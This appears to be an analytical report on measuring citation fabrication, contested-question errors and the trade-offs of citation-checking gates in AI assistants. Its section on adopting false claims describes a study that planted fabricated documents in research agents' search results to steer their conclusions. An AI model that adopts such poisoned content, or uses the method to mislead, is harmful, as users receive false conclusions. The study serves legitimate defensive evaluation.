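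Systems built on the same model family fabricated links at very different rates, which a raw score for the underlying model would not have predicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated 4.8% of its links with ordinary web search and 13.3% as a deep research agent. The longer process alone may not explain the increase, because OpenAI's deep research agent fabricated only 3.5%. About 65% of that agent's broken links led to pages that had once existed, whereas every broken link from four of OpenAI's simpler search models appeared to be fabricated. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not see inside the product to check.

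### When a check fails or is absent

One argument for scoring the model alone is that the checks around it sometimes fail, and developers may later change or remove them. In those cases, the model's own score indicates what would reach the user. This score is also useful to anyone who plans to put the same model into a different product.

The study of web addresses shows how much the effect of a check can depend on the model. The researchers built a tool that tests whether a link opens and looks for an archived copy if it doesn't. Three models could use the tool while answering 435 questions, and replace or drop bad links before the user saw them. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

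An earlier trial used the same tool with GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model. GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work. An evaluator who knew only that a product had a link checker would not know which result to expect.

The figure of 0.6% for GPT-5.1 is probably too low. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* lists 0.6% of the model's final links as dead and another 1.8% as likely fabricated. The tool could not classify a further 19.7%, often because a site blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified links from the three models in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, GPT-5.1's figure would rise by about two points, so a total of 4% to 5% is more likely. That is still far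 below the starting figure of 16%, which would also rise if it included dead links among the unclassified ones.

The tool tests only whether a page exists, so it catches citations to nonexistent pages but no other kind of citing failure.

### A check on medical claims

A gate that reads the sources can catch more errors, but it also makes more mistakes. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, built a system that answers questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 first writes an answer without access to the guidelines. A second model splits the answer into claims and compares each one with passages retrieved from the guidelines. If a passage seems to refute a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrites the claim, and the system repeats the process up to three times.

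In this system, the draft comes from memory, so the draft score is also the memory score. The system answered 160 questions three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines, producing 1,920 final answers. Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of them, or 1.7%, contained a genuine error.

That figure counts only errors in claims that the checker was still flagging at the end, so it omits wrong claims that the checker accepted. To estimate how common those were, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found 5 wrong. The sample deliberately included all 11 claims that another model had disputed among the 300 it examined, and these were wrong much more often than the rest. After correcting for this oversampling, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

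A rate of 3.2% per claim is much worse than 1.7% per answer, because the checker accepted 14,274 claims, or about seven per answer. If the wrong claims fell at random, about 21% of answers would contain at least one. The confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 5% to 40%, and the estimate would be lower if the errors clustered in a few answers. Either way, the true share of answers with an error is likely to be several times the reported 1.7%.

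The five errors were mostly small, and none involved made-up information. Two gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. But a threshold is the kind of thing a doctor would look up, and an error like this is hard to notice.

The researchers also read all 606 claims that the checker had refuted on the first pass. Depending on the search method, 45% to 51% were true hallucinations. Most of the others were correct claims that the checker had misjudged. These misjudgments did harm because the rewriting stage tried to fix the correct claims. Of the 49 genuine errors that the checker still flagged in final answers, 17 had come from the correction process.

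In any one run, the checker caught only 36% to 41% of the hallucinations that the full audit later confirmed. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%. A system that runs the check once would therefore deliver many of the errors in its draft. This is strong evidence that a model that makes fewer errors would still make the system safer, even when its drafts are checked before delivery.

### Finding the stage that failed

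A developer who sees a low full-pipeline score needs to know which part to fix. Comparing that score with the model's raw score narrows the search but may not identify the faulty part, because most systems have more than two parts.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, reconstructed the visible steps of six research agents on 100 difficult questions and checked each claim against the pages the agent had retrieved. They called a claim fabricated if no retrieved page supported it, and misattributed if the cited page did not support it but another retrieved page did.

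| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% |

OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity have almost the same total error rate, but better matching of claims to pages could remove over half of Perplexity's errors and only a third of OpenAI's. The researchers chose questions on which two other agents had done badly, so these rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see.

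They also found failures in understanding the request, a stage that the four-part multiplication leaves out. Gemini's agent missed 18.8% of the conditions in users' questions and OpenAI's missed 4.2%. An answer that misses a condition can be accurate and well sourced but still useless, such as one about part-time jobs when the user asked for full-time ones.

In a system made of several agents, one agent may pass an error to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traces errors through three open-source research systems. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, "searchers" collect material from web pages, "researchers" turn it into notes, and an "orchestrator" writes the final report. A language model compares sentences from each agent with the material that agent received. The comparison treats this material as correct, so an agent is not blamed for errors already in it.

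The researcher agents introduced errors in 70.8% of their sampled sentences, and the orchestrator did so in 30.9%. Yet the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports because, according to the paper, many sentences written by other agents never reach the report. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation problems, such as leaving out a source, and the rest were claims that its material did not support.

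The method probably exaggerates the orchestrator's share. It works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent it finds that made a mistake. If a researcher misreads a page and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The classifications are also uncertain, since they exactly matched human judgements for only 76% of 50 test sentences.

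The diagnosis still led to two simple repairs, which the paper tested separately on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with short extracts from the web pages, because the extracts had errors only 3.8% of the time. The other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each repair raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70% and left the quality of the reports unchanged. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so confirming the gain would take a larger test. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction.

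After the second repair, the orchestrator's share of errors fell to 77.0% and the researchers' share rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. The shares have to add up to 100%, so reducing errors at one stage raises the share from the others, even if they perform no worse than before. Developers therefore need the number of errors at each stage as well as the percentages.

### What would settle the choice

Someone choosing between finished products should give most weight to full-pipeline accuracy and the share of questions each product declines. A developer choosing a model to build on also needs the draft score, because the new product will have different checks.

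The dispute would matter much less if evaluators reported both scores on the same questions, along with the losses at every stage. They could record the model's answer without retrieval, the documents it then retrieved, its draft, its citations, the gate's decisions and the delivered answer. From these records, anyone could calculate all three raw scores and count the questions that each stage lost or rescued. Because the counts would all come from the same questions, evaluators wouldn't have to assume that failures are independent.

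Two studies have used parts of this design. Masimov and colleagues gave the same first draft to all four search methods, so differences at the first check could come only from the search or the checker. To measure losses from searching, Ma and colleagues did part of the search for Qwen3-VL-8B by giving it only the one relevant document instead of several, and its average answer score rose from 53.3 to 66.7. Neither study provides the full set of figures, because *CiteVQA* has no gate and the cardiology audit covered the flagged claims but only a small sample of the accepted ones, too few to estimate the drafts' accuracy.

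The records would also show whether the choice of score affects a decision. If two assistants rank in the same order on the draft score and on full-pipeline accuracy, a buyer can use either score. If the order changes, the losses at each stage would show whether the better model has a poor search tool, makes citation errors or has good answers blocked at the gate.

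## How to count fabrication on contested questions

A fabrication rate averaged over all questions can hide a much higher rate on contested ones. Suppose assistants A and B each answer 900 settled questions and 100 contested ones. A invents material in 9 answers to settled questions and 20 answers to contested ones. For B, the counts are 27 and 2. Both have an overall rate of 2.9%, but A invents material ten times as often as B on contested questions.

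The average also depends on the share of questions that are contested. If a quarter of the questions were contested, A's overall rate would be about 5.8%, even though A had not changed. The rate for contested questions should therefore be calculated separately. Readers may also be least likely to notice fabrications on these questions. Other sources will usually contradict a fabrication on a settled question, but readers expect sources to disagree on a contested one.

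The field seems to have no settled definition of contested fabrication. An evaluator can apply the working definition without knowing the right answer to the question. Most political questions have no known true answer, as the Stanford researcher Andrew Hall says in The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, but an evaluator can still find out whether a named economist holds the view that an assistant attributes to her.

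### Choosing the questions

A question can be settled even when its topic is controversial. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, covers ten claims on news topics that the company describes as controversial. All ten claims are provably false, so credible sources do not disagree about them. An evaluator who chose questions by topic would include settled questions like these in the denominator for contested questions.

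*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) offers a better rule, which defines how a model should answer a question based on how the search results for it relate to one another. Its benchmark, CONFLICTS, contains 458 questions with an average of 9.2 web search results each, and annotators classified the relationship among the results for each question.

| Relation between sources | Example | Questions | Expected answer |
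|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | 161 | A direct answer with no alternatives |
| Complementary | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | 115 | The partial answers combined, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | 115 | A neutral summary of the positions |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | 62 | The most recent figure |
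| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 5 | The reliable sources' answer |

Only the 115 questions with conflicting opinions or findings count as contested here. To separate them from questions whose answers are complementary, annotators asked whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers. Someone can believe that buses are faster in one city and cars in another, but not that fasting is both advisable and inadvisable for the same patient.

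Annotators need the full documents to apply this test. When Cattan and colleagues searched for when Toyota first came, the snippets gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car.

The labels in CONFLICTS describe the results Google returned, which may differ from what credible sources say. If a search finds only one side of a real debate, the question will look settled. An evaluator testing for fabrication should therefore decide in advance which kinds of source count as credible, and search them independently of the assistant. A question counts as contested if at least two of those sources give incompatible answers, and the difference isn't due to the sources' dates or to different interpretations of the question.

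The number of contested questions also limits how small a difference a test can detect. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) sets aside 13 of its 115 contested questions for choosing settings, which leaves 102 for testing. If an assistant invented something in 5 of 102 answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 11%, which is too wide to tell two fairly good assistants apart.

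Other collections could supply more contested questions. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) lists several, including WikiContradict, a set of human-annotated contradictions between Wikipedia passages. Two passages can contradict each other because one is wrong, so an evaluator would have to filter these questions first. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study of US election information, includes five prompts per state on past controversies or disputed claims, alongside its ordinary voting questions. An evaluator could calculate a separate fabrication rate for these five prompts, but would first have to check that each is still contested, since some of the controversies may now be settled.

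### Scoring an answer

Before collecting any answers, the evaluator writes a record for each contested question. It lists each position that credible sources hold, who holds it, and where and when they state it, along with any survey or review that shows how widely experts hold each position. For the fasting question, the sources in CONFLICTS include one that reports weight loss and lower insulin needs in a few small studies, one that advises people with diabetes against fasting, and one that calls it an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes.

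A grader then compares each answer with the record and looks for four errors. The examples below are invented.

| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A trial in a journal that does not exist | Look up the reference |
| Invented quotation | Words in quotation marks that a real guideline does not contain | Search the guideline's full text |
| Position credited to someone who does not hold it | "The diabetes charity opposes all fasting", when it only warns people who take insulin | Read the charity's own statements |
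| Invented consensus | "Doctors agree that fasting is safe" | Compare with the record |

An answer with one or more of these errors counts once. Suppose graders find 22 errors in 16 of 100 answers: 6 invented sources, 2 invented quotations, 9 wrongly credited positions and 5 invented consensuses. The contested fabrication rate is 16%. An evaluator who only looked up references would find at most 6 of the 16 answers, so the total for each type of error should appear beside the rate.

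If the charity does hold the position but the citation leads to the wrong page, the error is a misattribution, not a fabrication. If the position is missing from the record, the grader has to search further, because the record may omit a real minority view. A position that the grader can neither find nor rule out stays unresolved. If 16 of 100 answers are confirmed fabrications and 5 more are unresolved, the evaluator would report a range of 16% to 21%.

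A claim that "most experts" hold a view is harder to grade than a claim that "experts agree", because a grader can contradict the "most experts" claim only with a count of expert opinion. Without that count, the grader should leave the claim unresolved.

An assistant may also repeat a fabrication from a real page. If a blog made up a quotation and the assistant copied it with a correct citation, the assistant fabricated nothing, but its user is still misled. This error, adopting a false claim, should be counted separately because the remedy is better source selection. A developer who saw only a fabrication rate might try to fix the writing stage instead.

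### One-sided answers and false balance

An answer that describes one position accurately, cites it correctly and leaves out the other side is one-sided, but it contains no fabrication. False balance is the opposite fault, in which an answer gives a marginal view the same weight as a widely held one.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured one-sidedness by asking search assistants and deep research agents debate questions worded to favour one side. A language model labelled each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral towards that side. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. A one-sided answer counted as overconfident if it also had the highest of five confidence grades.

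By this measure, 54.7% of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 63.1% of YouChat's and 94.8% of Copilot's. Deep research reduced overconfidence compared with ordinary search. The measure is simple to apply, but an answer passes if it has a single opposing sentence and fails if it has only neutral statements. It doesn't detect false balance, because it ignores how much support each side has.

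Combining one-sidedness and fabrication in one score would create a worse problem, because the score could hide fabrication. An assistant that finds sources for only one side of a debate could pass the one-sidedness test by making up an opponent, and the combined score might not fall. Separate scores would show less one-sidedness and more fabrication.

*DeepTRACE* also measures groundedness, the extent to which an answer's sources support its statements. It found that 74.6% of the statements from YouChat's deep research mode and 97.5% of those from Perplexity's were not supported by any listed source. These are not fabrication rates, since an unsupported statement can be true and come from the model's memory. The 97.5% is also doubtful as a measure of groundedness. Zhan and colleagues found errors in only 22% of the claims by Perplexity's agent, though on different questions and with a different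 method. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that *DeepTRACE*'s grading program had a correlation of only 0.62 with human judgements on 100 checks of support.

A combined failure rate does not separate fabrication from other failures. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a study by the start-up Forum AI in which 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so at least 54% must have failed without one. The combined rate does not show whether those answers were biased, poorly sourced or both, or how many of the factual errors were fabricated.

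### Invented sources on political questions

Just Facts, an American research institute, counted invented sources in a test of political questions. James Agresti, its president, describes the test in *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026). The institute gave 100 multiple-choice questions to paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude, and asked each chatbot for the web addresses of its sources. One question was whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation. The chatbots gave 326 correct answers out of 400, but fewer than half of the 419 sources they provided were valid.

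| Just Facts' judgement | Sources | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exists and is valid | 192 | 46% |
| Page does not exist | 104 | 25% |
| Does not answer the question | 77 | 18% |
| Unrelated to the issue | 18 | 4% |
| States the opposite of the answer | 15 | 4% |
| Demonstrably false | 13 | 3% |

Of the 104 missing pages, 86 did not appear in the Internet Archive or Google. If the chatbots made up all 86, 21% of the sources were invented. The false attribution rate is harder to work out, because the 13 pages that Just Facts judged false may still support the chatbots' answers. If those 13 are not counted as failures, the rate is 47% to 51%, depending on whether the other 18 missing pages are.

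These figures measure fabrication only on settled questions. Agresti writes that Just Facts worded its questions to leave "no gray area" about the right answer, so the questions belong in the denominator for settled questions. The figures may also overstate how often the chatbots invent sources in ordinary use, because Just Facts chose questions that tend to elicit popular falsehoods and supplied them in a spreadsheet. It also set the right answers and judged the sources itself, although it published its data and had outside academics review the study.

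### Adopting false claims

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether research agents adopt false conclusions from documents planted among their search results. They wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 tasks from *DeepResearch Bench*, then used a language model to produce supporting documents in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or posts. They added these documents to the search results of two open-source research frameworks, each running on three different models. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

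None of the reports adopted the false conclusions without planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one. Adding more documents made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three. Timing mattered much more. The rate was 40.5% when the agents saw the documents before starting their research and 85.5% when they saw them just before writing the report. This may be because an agent that sees a false document early has more time to find evidence against it.

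The rate measures adoption, meaning how often the agents accepted false conclusions that the researchers had invented. An agent that cites a planted document for its conclusion would pass a support test. The rate was 0% without planted documents, but the researchers looked for only one particular conclusion per task, so the agents may have invented others. The conclusions were also false beyond dispute, as the researchers had checked them against authoritative sources. The results are a good reason to track adoption separately from fabrication, but they don't provide a fabrication rate for contested questions.

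Chatbots seem to adopt false claims less often on the open web. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, and all of them rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The two tests' rates can't be compared directly, because Zhu and colleagues made sure that a convincing false document was among the agents' search results, whereas NPR's chatbots may often have found a fact-check first.

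### Sceptical and believing users

An assistant's sources may also depend on what the user seems to believe. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested assistants on 100 claims about health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues, all of which fact-checkers had debunked. They wrote six prompts for each claim, three from a sceptical user who wanted to verify it and three from a user who believed it and wanted confirmation.

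The researchers rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, and left out sites without a rating. They used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported each factual statement.

| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Statements supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% |
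| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% |

The user's belief made little difference. The largest change was for GPT-4o, whose share of non-credible sources rose from 1.8% with the sceptical user to 2.7% with the believing one, but the confidence intervals overlap. The share of supported statements changed by at most 1.2 percentage points for any assistant. Vykopal and colleagues conclude that believing users face a slightly higher risk, but their data support this only weakly.

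The percentages of non-credible sources are small partly because they are calculated over all the sources cited. GPT-4o listed about 14 sources per conversation, and 14% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site. How much a response relied on non-credible sources also varied. When Qwen Chat cited any, they supported about 60% of the factual statements in the response.

The study by Vykopal and colleagues measures credibility and groundedness, neither of which is the same as fabrication. A statement can count as unsupported just because its support lies outside the five short extracts given to the grading model. Every claim in the test had already been debunked, so the questions are settled in the sense used here, although the study calls its topics, which include the war in Ukraine and climate change, contested.

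### Settled questions wrongly called disputed

An assistant can lower its contested fabrication rate by saying "Experts disagree" more often, because it will then invent fewer consensuses. But it may also begin to say so when experts agree. The rate misses this error because it covers only contested questions, so the evaluator also needs a set of settled questions.

Suppose a developer changes an assistant to hedge more and tests it on 100 contested and 300 settled questions.

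| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contested answers with an invention | 20 of 100 (20%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Settled questions called disputed | 3 of 300 (1%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| Both errors pooled | 23 of 400 (5.75%) | 23 of 400 (5.75%) |

A developer who reported only the first row would claim a drop of 12 points. Reporting only the pooled rate would also mislead, because that rate is unchanged even though the assistant now makes a different kind of error. The 5% should appear beside the 8% so that readers can weigh the two errors.

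The trade-off also differs in ordinary use, where settled questions may be far more common. If 50 of every 1,000 questions are contested, the change prevents 6 answers with inventions and adds 38 false disputes. That is acceptable only to someone who considers an invention more than six times as bad as a false dispute.

The settled questions should also include some on controversial topics, such as those in the NPR and NewsGuard tests, where an assistant has more reason to hedge. An assistant is unlikely to call the sailing date of the Titanic disputed, so a set made up only of such questions would make hedging look almost harmless.

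Graders should not penalise every mention of disagreement. "Some websites claim that Ukraine bombed the monastery, but Russia shelled it" accurately reports a false claim. Vykopal and colleagues had to create a separate category for such statements because their grading program often misclassified them as contradicted by the evidence. An answer that says bus and car times depend on the city does not fabricate a dispute either, so complementary questions should stay out of the settled set or have their own rule.

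An assistant can also avoid inventions by declining to answer, so the number of refusals in each set should accompany both rates.

### Who decides what is contested

Evaluators disagree mainly about whose judgement should determine the list. Many rely on experts, official bodies and news outlets with good ratings, which keeps propaganda from turning a settled question into a contested one. If every source counted equally, anyone able to publish enough pages could create a dispute. Vykopal and colleagues tested four assistants and found about 130 citations to disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

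Critics of this approach can reply that the ratings reflect the raters' own views. Vykopal and colleagues accept that their ratings may have regional or cultural biases. A credible set of sources can also lean one way. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that search-enabled models cited a mix of sources that leaned left politically, although NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of them generally credible. Two evaluators could therefore use only credible sources and still record different positions.

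Letting the evaluator decide alone can cause problems even when the evaluator tries to avoid disputed questions. In one question, Just Facts asked whether the death rate in the main Pfizer and Moderna vaccine trials was higher among people who took the vaccine or the placebo. Its answer is "About the same", because the rate was 13% higher in the vaccine group but the difference was not statistically significant. Just Facts marked Claude wrong for choosing the vaccine group, although someone who read the question literally could defend that choice. When Claude later added that real-world evidence had reversed the finding, Just Facts judged this false as well. To do so, it had to take a side on whether observational studies can overturn a trial's result, which is a question of method.

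Companies also object to how evaluators grade their products. Google told NPR that many of its "failed" responses had given useful context and links. Anthropic asked to review the data behind Forum AI's study, in which the start-up's own model graded the answers. Publishing the questions, the record of positions and the grades would let outsiders check such complaints, though it would not settle whether the evaluators had asked the right questions.

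Data on how often independent people agree about the list would help more. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each classify the same 400 questions, each calls 100 of them contested, and they agree on 360. Their observed agreement is 90%. If they had classified at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or about 0.73. They agreed less on the questions that matter most, which are the 120 that at least one of them called contested. Both called 80 of these contested and only one did so for the other 40, so they disagreed on a third.

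The published figures do not resolve the dispute. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.83 for a human check of 100 samples, but GPT-4o had deliberately inserted the conflicts, and real disagreements are probably harder to recognise. In CONFLICTS, two annotators with linguistic expertise classified each question independently and then discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result. That process probably improves the final labels, but they do not show how often the annotators disagreed at first.

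A better test would recruit people with different politics, nationalities and expertise, and have them classify the same questions from the same documents before seeing any assistant's answers. If people from different groups agreed about as often as people within a group, the rule would mostly determine the list, but if they agreed much less often, the list would depend on who made it.

The evaluator could then calculate the contested fabrication rate on each group's list and on the questions that appear in both lists. If the assistants rank in the same order all three times, the choice of assistant does not depend on who made the list. If the order changes, the evaluator should publish all three rates and identify the questions that changed it.

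## What it costs to suppress false citations

A developer can reduce false citations by asking the model for fewer citations, filtering them more strictly or letting the assistant decline more questions. Each of these also loses some correct citations, and how many depends largely on how common false citations were to begin with. Similarly, an assistant that hedges more will claim a false consensus less often, but it will also call more settled questions disputed.

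### A gate on the thousand claims

In the example of 1,000 claims that need a source, the assistant cites one source for each of 800 claims, and 80 of those citations are false. Suppose the developer adds a gate that removes 90% of false citations and 10% of correct ones.

| | Before the gate | Removed | After the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct citations | 720 | 72 | 648 |
| False citations | 80 | 72 | 8 |
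| All citations | 800 | 144 | 656 |
| False attribution rate | 10% | | 1.2% |
| Citation rate | 80% | | 65.6% |

The gate removes 72 of the 80 false citations (90%) and 72 of the 720 correct ones (10%). The false attribution rate falls by almost nine-tenths, but half of the citations removed are correct.

The new citation rate holds only if the gate deletes the citation and leaves the claim. Readers then see 344 claims without a source instead of 200, and they can't tell which ones had a good source before the gate ran. If the gate deletes the claim as well, 856 claims remain and 656 of them have a citation, a rate of 76.6%. The loss then looks much smaller, although the same 72 correct citations are gone, along with their claims. A developer should therefore report the number of correct citations delivered as well as the rate.

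Now suppose that only 16 of a better model's 800 citations (2%) are false. The same gate removes about 14 false citations and 78 correct ones, so about 84% of the citations it removes are correct. It lowers the false attribution rate from 2% to 0.2% and the citation rate from 80% to 70.7%.

### How the base rate changes a gate

The base rate is the share of citations that are false before the gate runs. The number of correct citations that a gate removes for each false one is:

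(f ÷ s) × (1 − p) ÷ p

Here p is the share of citations that are false, s is the share of false citations that the gate catches, and f is the share of correct citations that it removes. For the gate above, the result is 1 when 10% of citations are false, 5.4 when 2% are false, and 11 when 1% are false. So if the model improves and the gate stays the same, the gate can end up removing too many correct citations for each false one it catches.

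Tests of programs that flag false citations often include many false ones, which hides how often the flags would be wrong if false citations were rare. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) compares programs that check references taken from PDFs. Excluding a smaller group of ambiguous references, GPT-5.5 correctly flagged 1,019 of 1,132 hallucinated references and wrongly flagged 50 of 1,015 real ones, so about 95% of these flags were right. If only 2% of references were hallucinated and the error rates stayed the same, about 27% of its flags would be right.

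Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they considered how often conference papers contain invented references. The cautious checker they developed alongside their benchmark rarely flags a real paper, yet at a realistic base rate only about one in four of its flags would be correct. When they let GPT-5.1 make five tool calls per reference, it caught more invented references than the cautious checker, but its false-positive rate was roughly nine times as high because it flagged a reference as soon as one database failed to find it. Real papers are missing from some databases, so under that rule each extra search adds another chance of a false alarm. Results improved when a fixed rule combined the findings from three of the four databases, which suggests that the fault was in how the system used its searches.

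The errors a gate is built to catch may also be common in one use and rare in another. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a gate for AI systems that store memories of conversations. It flags a memory that drops a hedge or the name of the person who made a claim, as when "someone said Alice was promoted" becomes "Alice was promoted". In Kwon's labelled samples, this failure accounted for 55% of the bad memories from conversations full of hearsay but only 7% of the bad memories from business email.

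In a test on 44 real memories, 20 of them bad, the gate caught 95% of the bad ones, and 73% of the memories it flagged were bad. Those figures imply that it flagged 19 bad memories and 7 of the 24 good ones. If only 5% of memories were bad and the gate made errors at the same rates, about 15% of its flags would be right. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it supports Kwon's advice to find out how common the failure is before choosing a detector.

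Overall accuracy is a poor measure of any of these gates. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports separate results for supported and unsupported citations because overall accuracy changes with the proportion of each. In the thousand-claim example, the gate classifies 90% of citations correctly, but a gate that removed nothing would do equally well. If only 2% of citations were false, the gate that removed nothing would be 98% accurate, while the working gate would still be 90% accurate.

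### Choosing a threshold

Many gates give each citation a score and remove those on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose the score is q, the probability that the citation is false. Let B be the cost of delivering a false citation and G the cost of removing a correct one. Removing the citation is worthwhile when

q × B > (1 − q) × G, or equivalently q > G ÷ (G + B)

If showing a false citation is nine times as bad as removing a correct one, the gate should remove any citation with more than a 10% chance of being false. The threshold rises to 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and to 75% if removing a correct citation is three times as bad as showing a false one.

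The rule only works if the scores are accurate probabilities in ordinary use. About one in ten citations with a score of 10% should be false. If a gate is tuned on a test set in which half the citations are false, its scores will generally be too high for a product in which only 2% are false.

When the scores aren't probabilities, a developer can compare two thresholds and count what the stricter one adds. Naser's audit of references from ten models allows a rough comparison. Per 1,000 references, the lenient cutoff of 65 points would remove 174 and the strict cutoff of 80 would remove 417. A language model checked 75 references from below the lenient cutoff and found that 8 were real. It also checked 75 from between the two cutoffs and confirmed 71. If those samples are typical, the lenient cutoff would remove about 155 false references and 19 real ones, and the strict cutoff would remove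 about 168 false references and 249 real ones.

| Cutoff | Removed per 1,000 | Real works | Not confirmed as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 points | 174 | 19 | 155 |
| 80 points | 417 | 249 | 168 |
| Added by the stricter cutoff | 243 | 230 | 13 |

The stricter cutoff removes about 18 more real works for each additional reference that the model could not confirm. That is hard to justify if the aim is only to remove invented works. It is more reasonable if the developer also wants to remove real works with wrong details, since many of the 230 have them.

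Some errors are so hard to detect that no threshold works well. In Verma's test on court opinions, nearly every model caught the easiest errors. The hardest errors cite the right case but point to the wrong place in it. GPT-4o caught 60.6% of these, the highest share of any model with the basic prompt, and wrongly flagged 34.9% of valid citations. If one citation in ten had this kind of error, removing every citation flagged at those rates would remove about five valid citations for each bad one. A prompt that tied the model more closely to the page's text caught more errors but also raised the false-positive rate.

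### Numbers with the wrong source

*Beyond fabrication* examines papers written by nine AI agents. The agents left behind the files from their experiments, so the researchers could look for the source of each number. Of the 53 numbers that annotators could not trace to a proper source, only 6 were missing from the files. The other 47 appeared there as the result of a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the method it was meant to improve on. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimated that about 81% of unsupported numbers had a wrong source.

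A check that only looks for the number somewhere in the files will therefore miss most errors. The paper's strict checker finds each entry that rounds to the reported number and scores how many words the entry's label shares with the sentence or table cell where the number appears. It then repeats the search with ten nearby unreported values, called decoys. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the number only if its score is high enough and beats every decoy's score, since otherwise the match could be a coincidence.

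Of the 85 numbers the strict checker certified, 78 were traceable, a precision of 0.92. It certified about half of the traceable numbers in the sample, but the researchers had included extra certified numbers. Weighting to correct for this lowers the share to between 34% and 39%.

The researchers also gave the closest matching entries to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and asked it to judge each number. If a gate removed everything a check did not accept, the four methods would have the following effects.

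| Check | Unsupported numbers removed, of 53 | Traceable numbers removed, of 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 3 | 0 |
| Language model | 34 | About 8 |
| Word overlap | 45 | 63 |
| Word overlap and decoys (strict) | 46 | 80 |

Switching from the language model to word overlap removes 11 more unsupported numbers but also about 55 more traceable ones, or about five traceable numbers for each unsupported one. Adding the decoys removes one more unsupported number and 17 more traceable ones. On this sample, adding them is worthwhile only for someone who considers an unsupported number more than 17 times as harmful as the loss of a traceable one.

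The decoys do guard against a different error, certifying a value that is itself wrong. When the researchers tested the checker on deliberately falsified values, word overlap alone certified 18.9% of them and the strict checker certified 1.3%. Few of the agents' real errors were of this kind, so the benefit barely appears in the table. A developer who expected agents to make up numbers would have more reason to keep the decoys.

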